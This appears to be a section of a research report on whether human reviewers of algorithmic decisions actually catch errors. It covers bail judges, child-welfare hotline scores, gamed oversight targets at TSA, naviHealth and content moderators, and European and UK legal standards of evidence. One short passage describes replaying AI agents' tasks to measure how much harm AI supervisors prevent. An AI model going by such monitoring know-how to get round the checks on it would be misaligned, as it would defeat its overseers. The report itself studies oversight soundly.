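Utah's compensating advantage is that judges make the first release decision from written files, without a hearing, and Imai and colleagues obtained everything the judges saw, including the arresting officer's statement. They can therefore compare people with similar files who received different decisions, and use the outcomes of those released to estimate what would have happened to the others. This lets them estimate results for the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. The method works only if nothing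 outside the files influenced both the decision and the person's later behaviour.

They also question what counts as preventing an error. Some people would be rearrested whether or not the judge required bail, and for others bail might lead to a new offence. A judge who overrides a release recommendation prevents a crime only if bail would change what the person does. The Dane County analysis counts the override as correct whenever the person would have been rearrested after release, even if bail would have made no difference.

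### Comparing judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates skill from leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of people. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

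The comparison has three steps:

1. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the researchers ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.
2. Some of those people were in fact detained, so their outcomes are missing. But the court's shift system assigns judges almost at random, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, and extend the line to a release rate of 100 percent.
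3. They subtract the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent of all judges did worse than releasing people at random. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90 and 10 percent figures.

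Without random assignment, the data would barely have narrowed down the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. That share ranged from 0 to 98 percent when Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, and then that all of them would have.

The comparison with random release is uncertain. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent missed court or were rearrested. The extended line implies that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. By subtraction, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points, which grows to almost 12 points in the estimate for detained defendants because they are only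 17 percent of the total. The 69 percent figure is therefore imprecise too, with a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger, and it held up when the researchers changed the method of extending the line and the definition of misconduct.

The estimates are too noisy to grade individual judges reliably, but they reflect lasting differences between judges. For the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of the data correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second, after adjustment for noise. Judges' override rates had no significant relationship with their performance. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

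This design and the Dane County trial can reach opposite conclusions about the same judge. If an algorithm recommends detention too often, a judge who releases more people reduces the number of unnecessary detentions even if she picks them at random. That reduction is an improvement on the Dane County measure but not on the one used by Angelova and colleagues, which holds the release rate fixed. An office therefore needs the Dane County measure to learn whether review helps the people affected, and the fixed-rate measure to learn whether its reviewers can recognise errors.

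Other natural experiments show that judges may follow an algorithm more closely for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, while misconduct changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, possibly because they made leniency less risky for the judge.

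Random assignment can also show how an override affects the person concerned. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used it to study parole officers and found that moving people to closer supervision than the algorithm recommended reduced reoffending among those moved. Closer supervision might have worked equally well for others, so the result doesn't show that the officers chose the right people.

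### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The software fault at Allegheny County's hotline showed staff wrong risk scores for real reports of child abuse, which researchers could not ethically have done. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Scores ran from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

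Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. Whatever score they saw, they investigated about the same share of the reports that should have reached the threshold of 18, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

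Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the fault wrongly pushed a report over the threshold, they declined to investigate 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for all reports over the threshold. The small gap suggests that they could tell wrong alerts from right ones, but not well. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides.

The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be misleading about a child, and the study can't show how often staff would notice. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because it made some database queries return zero while staff could still see the correct records in the county's data system. Staff had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. If the records themselves had been wrong,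 staff would have had much less evidence that a score was wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked what happened after the investigations. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that staff were right to investigate the reports with scores that were too low. The researchers could not check the reports staff declined in the same way, because nobody visited those families.

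Newer child-protection trials reduce this problem by measuring outcomes that can be observed whatever staff decide. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomized staff access to an algorithm in a trial with 4,681 observations and found that access cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a trial with 4,752 reports in Northampton County, access to a score increased services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Both trials show that an algorithm can improve people's decisions, but not how the algorithm would have performed alone.

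To measure directly how many errors review prevents, researchers would have to randomise the review itself. They can do this with AI agents because they can rerun the agents' tasks. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such replays to measure how much damage AI supervisors prevent, after subtracting the harm their interruptions cause. A benefits office can't replay a claim, but where the law allows it to issue some outputs automatically, it could skip review in a random half of those cases and compare the results.

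Such a trial can detect large effects but not small ones. Reviewer A's net gain of ten correct decisions in 10,000 lowers the error rate from 5.0 to 4.9 percent, and a trial would need about 740,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. Re-examining the overrides takes far less work when a panel can establish the right answers from the files.

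## What happens when an oversight measure becomes a target

People change their behaviour when their jobs depend on a number. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law, as usually worded, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When an oversight measure becomes a target, people may shift their effort to what it covers and neglect the rest, or they may corrupt the measurement, so that the number improves while the work stays the same. For example, a reviewer may check incomes carefully but skim addresses because the audit covers only incomes, or a manager may warn staff that a test is coming. A broader audit would help with the skimmed addresses but not with the manager's warnings.

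### A quota for overrides

Suppose staff accept all 10,000 of an algorithm's outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Their manager worries that nobody is checking and tells them to override 5 percent. If they pick 500 outputs at random, about 25 of those will be wrong. The staff correct these 25 errors but introduce 475 new ones by overriding correct outputs, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 950 (500 − 25 + 475). The override rate now equals the algorithm's error rate, so the overrides could easily be mistaken for careful review.

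The quota would add wrong decisions unless at least half of the 500 overrides fell on wrong outputs. Even a reviewer with A's sensitivity could not manage that. To reach the 5 percent quota, this reviewer would have to lower the criterion until they overrode about 229 wrong outputs and 271 correct ones, which would leave about 540 wrong decisions. With the criterion that is best when both kinds of error are equally harmful, the same reviewer would leave 438.

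Other targets fail in similar ways:

- Minimum review time: staff can leave a file open until the time has passed. Those who do use the time to read may have to take it from complicated claims, because the working day is no longer than before.
- Agreement with colleagues: the easiest way for two reviewers to agree is to accept the output that both of them see.
- Agreement with the algorithm: this target is a limit on overrides, so staff meet it by accepting outputs they think are wrong.
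- Planted-case scores: reviewers may look mainly for the kinds of error that the office plants, or learn to recognise the planted cases, as some airport screeners recognise artificial images.

### Covert tests at American airports

TSA, the American airport security agency, sends undercover testers through screening with knives, guns and simulated bombs. Local staff used to run many of these tests at their own airports. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones, though the detection rates are classified.

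TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. This is good evidence that the results were distorted but weaker evidence that pressure to score well distorted them, since an airport that runs out of unfamiliar testers will get inflated results even if nobody cheats.

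TSA then redesigned the programme so that headquarters staff and airport staff tested the same scenarios. In 2019, GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners detected fewer items when headquarters staff ran the test, and the gap exceeded the limit TSA had set for reliable results. The gap stayed within the limit for checked baggage, perhaps because those screeners don't meet the person who brings the bag.

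GAO's observers learned how screeners could find out about a test. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about tests because officials hid the items in the same bag every time. Leaks may not explain the whole gap, though. About 80 airport teams built their test items partly from materials they had bought, and some items may have been easier to spot. TSA had been reporting the airport teams' higher rates to the Office of Management and Budget as a measure of screeners' performance.

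In fiscal year 2018, TSA made the gap between screeners' detection rates in local and headquarters tests part of airport security directors' annual evaluations, which turned a check on one measure into another target. Suppose screeners detect 80 percent of items in local tests and 60 percent in headquarters tests. One director might make the local tests properly secret and bring the local rate down to 62 percent, while another might tip off screeners when headquarters staff arrive and bring the headquarters rate up to 78 percent. Both would cut the gap to two points, but only the first would have improved the testing, and you would need both rates to tell. The actual gap generally narrowed in early 2018, but the rates are classified, so the public cannot see which one changed.

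### A target for following the algorithm

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home stays for older people with private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, can approve further days. Only a doctor can refuse further days, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

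Reporting for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) obtained internal documents that set targets for how far patients' stays could depart from the algorithm's estimates. In 2022, case managers had to keep the total number of days within 3 percent of the algorithm's projection. For 2023, the limit was less than 1 percent. If the algorithm projected 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days. If one patient needed another week of intravenous antibiotics, the case managers would miss the target unless other patients left early.

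The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those that ended because the patient had to go back to hospital, so a patient's return to hospital would make the target easier to meet. If each of the ten patients has an estimate of ten days and one returns to hospital after three, the other nine can together stay eight days beyond their combined estimate.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline if they missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said that doctors made adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria, and that the 1 percent target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual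 patients. The documents show that the target existed, but how strongly it influenced decisions is less certain because that evidence comes mainly from a few former employees.

A target based on an algorithm's projected discharge dates also spoils any later check of the algorithm. If staff work to get patients out by the projected date, actual stays will match the projections whether or not the patients were ready to leave. A fair test would need patients whose case managers had neither seen the estimate nor been given a target based on it.

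Patients' families sued in November 2023. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The company told the court that its doctors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care, although care coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). These records could show whether people who departed from the tool's estimates lost pay or jobs. The judge left open whether the tool decided coverage. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, according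 to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Accuracy scores for content moderators

Social media companies pay contractors to decide which posts break their rules, and quality-control reviewers check a sample of the decisions. A moderator's "accuracy" is the share of those decisions that the reviewers agree with. At a site in Tampa, Florida, that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook, the target was 98 percent, and many moderators apparently could not meet it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). VICE reported that some moderators at Cognizant's Arizona site said they could lose their jobs over a low accuracy rate.

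Agreement with auditors is a reliable measure of a moderator's accuracy only if the auditors are reliable. If auditors are right about 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions, a moderator who never makes a mistake will score about 90 percent and miss a 98 percent target. To reach 98, the moderator has to predict the auditors' mistakes and copy them. Even a moderator whose true agreement rate is exactly 98 percent will miss the target by chance in about one week in four if auditors sample 50 decisions a week.

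Moderators under such a target have good reason to contest every mark against them. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2020) found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up time and attention and contributed to a rancorous atmosphere. Some disputes will correct the auditor's mistakes, but if moderators can raise their scores by persisting, the scores partly measure persistence. A company could reduce this problem by sending disputed posts to a second auditor who doesn't know what the moderator or the first auditor decided.

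### Remedies

A pair of measures is harder to game than one. A reviewer who overrides 5 percent of outputs at random will have a catch rate and a false override rate of about 5 percent each, and a reviewer who accepts everything will have zero for both. If an office requires a catch rate of at least 60 percent and a false override rate of at most 3 percent, neither approach meets both requirements, so reviewers have to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

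The pair of measures fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors, because they can then override those, accept everything else and score perfectly on both. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* says that test examples must look exactly like regular reviews, and that this is difficult when reviewers also consult a user's history. Re-examining a random sample of the real outputs that reviewers accepted would expose the problem by showing that they catch far fewer real errors than planted ones.

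A target for fewer successful appeals would reward staff for discouraging people from appealing. TSPA also warns that the decisions people appeal often differ from the rest. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned but only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials unexamined.

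The evidence is strongest for using independent testers, because TSA found its inflated results by bringing in outsiders. Such tests still take work to keep secret because word spreads among screeners. TSA's Inspection office, which runs separate covert tests, therefore tells the airport's director only just before they begin, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round. Outsiders are not always stricter, though. Pass rates on screeners' annual certification tests dipped in 2010 when TSA staff took over grading from a contractor, and officials said the new graders were less flexible. An outside opinion on a method is weaker evidence than outside testing. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says an advisory group found the company's accuracy audits well designed, provided that Facebook carried them out as described.

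Changing the test material makes it harder for staff to memorise. TSA may replace X-ray images that nearly everyone recognises, and its Inspection office excludes results from screeners it has already tested with the same item. But TSA also reconsiders images that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. If an office removed every hard case on those grounds, its scores would rise even if its reviewing had not improved. People who are not responsible for the scores should decide which cases to retire, and a few cases should stay in use for comparison over time.

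Scoring teams instead of individuals takes some pressure off each reviewer and gives a more precise result, but it also shifts the incentive to game the score onto the manager. At TSA, directors answered for their airports' results while local staff ran the tests. A team score therefore needs testers who don't report to the team's manager.

Organisations can also use the scores for training and keep them out of decisions about pay and dismissal. This gives staff less reason to game the measure, but only if they believe the scores won't be used against them. NaviHealth said it never judged employees on the 1 percent target in isolation, while former case managers described supervisors who were fixated on it. A written rule that bars managers from seeing individual scores would be more credible than a promise to weigh them fairly. The organisation would still need an exception for a reviewer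 who repeatedly misses obvious errors, to be applied after it has examined the cases and heard the reviewer's explanation.

### The case for measuring anyway

Oversight can also get worse when nobody measures it. Rare errors are easy to miss, and an office that never checks its reviewers cannot tell if they have stopped reading. Testing can also help without becoming a performance target, since planted targets improved detection in experiments by Becker and colleagues even without feedback.

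Measuring a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Poor results in covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general led to retraining for all TSA screeners in 2015, but the inspector general found deficiencies again in 2017. From 2015 onwards, TSA's Inspection office submitted nine security weaknesses to a new agency-wide process, which had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

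There is little evidence that rewards or penalties improve detection. Hit rates rose at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, where screeners with low scores can be required to take training, but the study had no comparison group of screeners who faced no consequences. The narrower gap between TSA's two sets of covert tests suggests that closer supervision made the tests more reliable, not that screeners found more weapons.

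A large organisation could test whether incentives improve oversight by telling a random half of its teams that their scores on planted cases will count in their evaluations, and giving the other half the same feedback with no consequences. A panel would then re-examine random samples of accepted outputs from both halves. If the first half catches more planted errors but misses just as many real ones as the second, those teams have learned to pass the test. If 2 percent of their accepted outputs contain errors, compared with 3 percent in the second half, and they override no more correct outputs than before, the incentive has worked. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the panel would need to review at least 3,800 files from each half, which would take more than 1,200 hours in total at ten minutes a file.

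## What regulators, courts and auditors accept as evidence

An office may know its reviewers' catch rate and never have to show it to an outsider. Regulators and courts more often ask for training records, job descriptions and case notes. Their demands fall into three groups:

- Proof of authority: the organisation appointed a competent reviewer who had the power to change the outcome.
- Proof of review: a person considered this particular case before the decision took effect.
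- Proof of effect: reviewers catch wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone.

An organisation can prove that a reviewer had authority and reviewed the cases even if the review did not make decisions more accurate. Reviewer B could hold a written mandate and a training certificate, and add a note to every file, yet leave 850 wrong decisions when there would have been 500 without review.

Disputes in Europe have mostly concerned authority and review because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if a human plays a meaningful part in the decision. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim that their reviewers play such a part, which gives regulators a reason to test the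 claim.

### The Uber rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a complaint by drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. As evidence of review, Uber mainly described its procedure. It said that specialists in its risk team examined the flagged accounts, and that at least two of them had to agree before the company closed an account.

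The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal judges did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the specialists had, and the judges also pointed to the lack of personal contact with the drivers. They concluded that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as automated, which entitled the drivers to information about the logic behind them.

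A rule that two people must agree proves at most that they had authority over the decision. It doesn't show what they looked at or whether they ever disagreed with the software. Case records could have filled part of this gap. If they had shown that the team cleared 150 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, the judges could have seen that the team influenced outcomes, though not whether it cleared the right drivers. Nobody in the case needed to establish a catch rate, because the question was whether people had made the decisions, not how well they had made them.

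In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper, the court ruled that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a person formally makes it.

An organisation can measure whether a decision depends mainly on a score. A lender could randomly vary which model's score its staff see, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues did with admissions officers. If the choice of model hardly affected decisions, the lender would have strong evidence that its staff did not simply follow the score.

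### Dutch guidance

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, invited comments on *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations. Much of the guide concerns reviewers' authority: whether they can depart from the algorithm, have enough time and feel safe from punishment. It cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

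The guide also suggests ways to test whether the review works. The simplest is to count how often reviewers reject the output, which the guide treats as a starting point for further investigation. Another is to run recurring "mystery-shopping" exercises, in which the organisation plants misleading data or outputs and checks that reviewers notice the errors. Reviewers can also make several decisions before the algorithm does, so that the organisation can compare their decisions with the algorithm's. The guide also asks whether reviewers know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, which they need to know to set a sensible criterion.

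Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends testing the human review before an algorithm goes live, to find out how long a case takes and what reviewers don't know. Organisations can put the results in their data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis that the GDPR requires for many such systems. These results would be much better evidence than the usual description of who reviews what.

But the guide has no pass mark and says it is not a checklist. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the consultation responses, reports that several respondents asked what legal status the document had. The authority published the final version in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guide as practical help for organisations that want to set up human intervention.

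The authority has also asked for evidence directly. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that government bodies need no specific law to use software that selects cases by risk for staff to assess with meaningful human intervention. They must investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later urged the Dutch tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against the legal requirements and send it by 1 December 2025. The test results, rather than the plan, would show whether staff catch bad selections.

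### British guidance and the recruitment findings

The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). High agreement alone is not enough. The ICO has also suggested giving reviewers misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the system. The Dutch guide drew part of its advice on training from the ICO's draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020).

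The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on solely automated decisions with a more permissive regime based on safeguards. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the new regime took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

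In March 2026, the ICO reported that most employers it asked about their recruitment software believed the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that the evidence suggested otherwise. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all.

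One of the ICO's case studies describes a manager who is trained to review every score. The manager studies the "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones, and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button and had the authority to decide otherwise.

An overall override rate can hide differences in how a manager treats each group of candidates. Suppose the software rates 100 of 1,000 applicants green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager turns down 40 of the green candidates after reading their answers and otherwise follows the ratings. The override rate is 4 percent, which might look like active review. But if the software wrongly rated 35 of the red candidates, the manager has caught none of those errors. The ICO expects meaningful involvement in the decision about each candidate, so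 an employer would need separate evidence for each colour.

These findings also show that an organisation's own description of its oversight is weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In it, 84 percent said they checked automated outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and only 2 percent reported no oversight. The employers whose processes the ICO judged to be automated could have given the same answers in good faith.

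An employer that cannot show meaningful involvement can now accept that its decisions are automated and offer the safeguards instead. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them put their case and contest the result, and have a person review the decision if they ask. The ICO's draft guidance chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the organisation should record how the person reviewed the decision and monitor the results. If reviewers regularly change contested decisions, the system may have a fault. Spot checks do not satisfy the duty to provide human review, because the affected person has to be able to start the review.

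This choice weakens the incentive to fake a review. It also shifts the burden to the people affected, since a wrong decision stands until they object. As with appeals, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change is weak evidence about the decisions nobody challenged.

The ICO's draft guidance may still change. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, a law firm's note, said the ICO expected to finish it later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's template for AI audits lists a policy review, staff interviews and an inspection of supporting records. Auditors can learn from these whether reviewers have authority and probably whether they use it, but they will learn the catch rate only if the organisation has already measured it.

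### The EDPS checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor comes closest to asking for proof of effect. Its checklist of May 2026 lets EU institutions assess how mature their own oversight is. Many items concern authority, such as a documented right to override and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal. Others would produce data about whether the review works:

- indicators for oversight, with error detection rate and override frequency as examples, which managers review periodically
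- regular injections of anomalies, where this harms neither individuals nor operators' performance, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond
- periodic tests of operators' decisions without the automated system
- records of how often operators agree and disagree with each other
- analysis of a defined share of decision logs, for example 10 percent, covering different outcomes such as approvals and refusals

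Together, the anomalies and the tests without the system would let an office compare decisions made with and without the system, as Taib, Partridge and colleagues did for mammogram readings with and without AI.

The institution has to define the checklist's measures itself, including whether an error detection rate is a share of all cases or of wrong outputs. Reviewer A corrected 200 errors in 10,000 cases, which is 2 percent of all cases but 40 percent of the wrong outputs, and only the second figure is a catch rate. The institution also needs to define agreement between operators. The EDPS's report of the previous year describes a version in which two operators assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's answers, but they could still agree because both deferred to the system's output.

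Checking a fixed percentage of logs may also produce a sample that is far too small or larger than necessary. If auditors re-examined all of Reviewer A's overrides and a tenth of the 9,610 accepted outputs, they could place the catch rate between about 33 and 51 percent. In an office with only 300 accepted outputs a year, a tenth is 30. If 3 percent of accepted outputs were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 40 percent of the time.

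The EDPS also warns in its 2025 report that auditors sample decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and that sampling does not protect people outside the sample. It therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

An institution could satisfy every item on the EDPS checklist and still have poor reviewers. It would satisfy the item on indicators by defining and reporting an error detection rate, even if the rate were 4 percent. The EDPS states that it did not design the checklist for formal compliance assessment, so the lack of a minimum rate is deliberate. A single minimum would also be hard to justify across tasks as different as recruitment and fraud detection. But each institution could set its own minimum before it sees the results, and explain why the remaining errors are acceptable.

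The checklist formally addresses only EU institutions, but others have begun to treat it as a model. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, recommends that companies track the checklist's indicators and report them to their boards.

### The EU AI Act and its standards

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed.

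Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control, normally for at least six months. DLA Piper notes that Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight.

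Most of these duties call for proof of authority. The logs may provide some proof of review, although six months is a short time to keep them when a dispute takes years. It is debatable whether the Act requires proof of effect. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for evidence that its design achieves this. The provider could answer that the word "aim" does not require results, and that it does not control how many cases a deployer gives each reviewer. No article sets a catch rate or requires a deployer to measure one.

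Regulators will not settle the question soon, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Technical standards could make the duties more specific. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105. Both documents were still drafts at the end of 2025.

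Organisations can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, for how they manage AI, including their policies and responsibilities. A certifier can confirm that a company has a process for overseeing its systems without testing whether the reviewers find errors. If the European standard also describes only features and procedures, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity without measuring its reviewers' performance.

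### Reader studies for medical devices

Medical device regulators have long asked for measurements of how well people and software perform together. When a company wants to sell software that helps doctors find disease in images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often expects a reader study. Doctors interpret the same images with and without the software, usually weeks apart, and researchers compare their answers with a diagnosis established by other means. The analysis accounts for differences between doctors as well as between images, so the result does not depend on a few unusually good doctors.

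In 2018, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. Part of the evidence was a study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases. With the software, they found more of the fractures and raised fewer false alarms. No data protection regulator requires a benefits office to provide this kind of proof of effect.

However, it measures something other than whether human oversight is meaningful. Suppose the software marks 90 of the 100 cancers in a reader study and misses the other 10.

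| | Marked by the software (90) | Missed by the software (10) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Doctors with the software | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| Software alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |

With the software, the doctors find 84 cancers instead of 75, which would count in the software's favour if false alarms did not increase. But they find only three of the cancers that the software missed, down from seven, and fewer cancers in total than the software marks by itself. A study that reported only the totals of 75 and 84 would show that the software helps the doctors, but not that the doctors are a good check on the software.

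Fixing this would take little extra work, because the researchers already have the data. They could report results separately for images the software got right and wrong, and add how the software performed alone, which companies commonly test anyway. The study would need enough software errors for a useful estimate, and ten is too few. Even then, it would describe volunteers tested before the product went on sale, so a hospital would have to repeat the test to learn about its own staff.

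### An evidence file that shows errors caught

The table sorts the instruments by the proof they ask for.

| Instrument | Authority | Review | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ruling | Reviewers' qualifications | Real influence on the decision | Not at issue |
| Dutch guidance | Training, time, freedom to override | Consideration of all relevant factors | Suggests tests with misleading data |
| ICO drafts | Discretion and competence | Involvement in each decision; a record of reviews on request | Monitoring of challenged decisions |
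| EDPS checklist | Mandate, training, power to halt the system | Decision logs and audits | Error detection rate, anomalies, unaided tests; no minimum |
| AI Act | Competence, training, support | Automatic logs | A general aim, no measure |
| Medical reader studies | Not the subject | Not the subject | Readers with and without the software |

An organisation that had to prove its reviewers catch errors could not do so with any one of these. Its file would need to hold:

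1. A definition of an error, with examples and degrees of seriousness, that the organisation settled before anyone counted.
2. An estimate of the algorithm error rate from a random sample, made by people who did not see the output or the reviewer's decision.
3. The catch rate and false override rate on planted cases, for each type of error and each direction, with the number of cases and reviewers behind them.
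4. The results of re-examining overrides and a random sample of accepted outputs, including the errors that reviewers introduced.
5. A comparison with decisions that reviewers made without the output.
6. The margins of error, the name of whoever ran the tests, and an account of how they kept the planted cases secret.
7. Training records, workloads and override rules, which help to explain a poor result.

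The file should also preserve what reviewers saw in individual cases. On a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, asks whether a hospital could reconstruct a doctor's override six months later: the information on the screen, the confidence score, the model version, and whether the doctor could still intervene. Another contributor points out that some of this exists only at the moment of the decision and is lost unless the software saves it then. These are individuals' opinions, not official guidance, but the point is sound, because a court that hears from one rejected applicant needs the record of that case. It could not determine from a catch rate of 80 percent whether the applicant's case was among the 20 percent of errors that reviewers missed.

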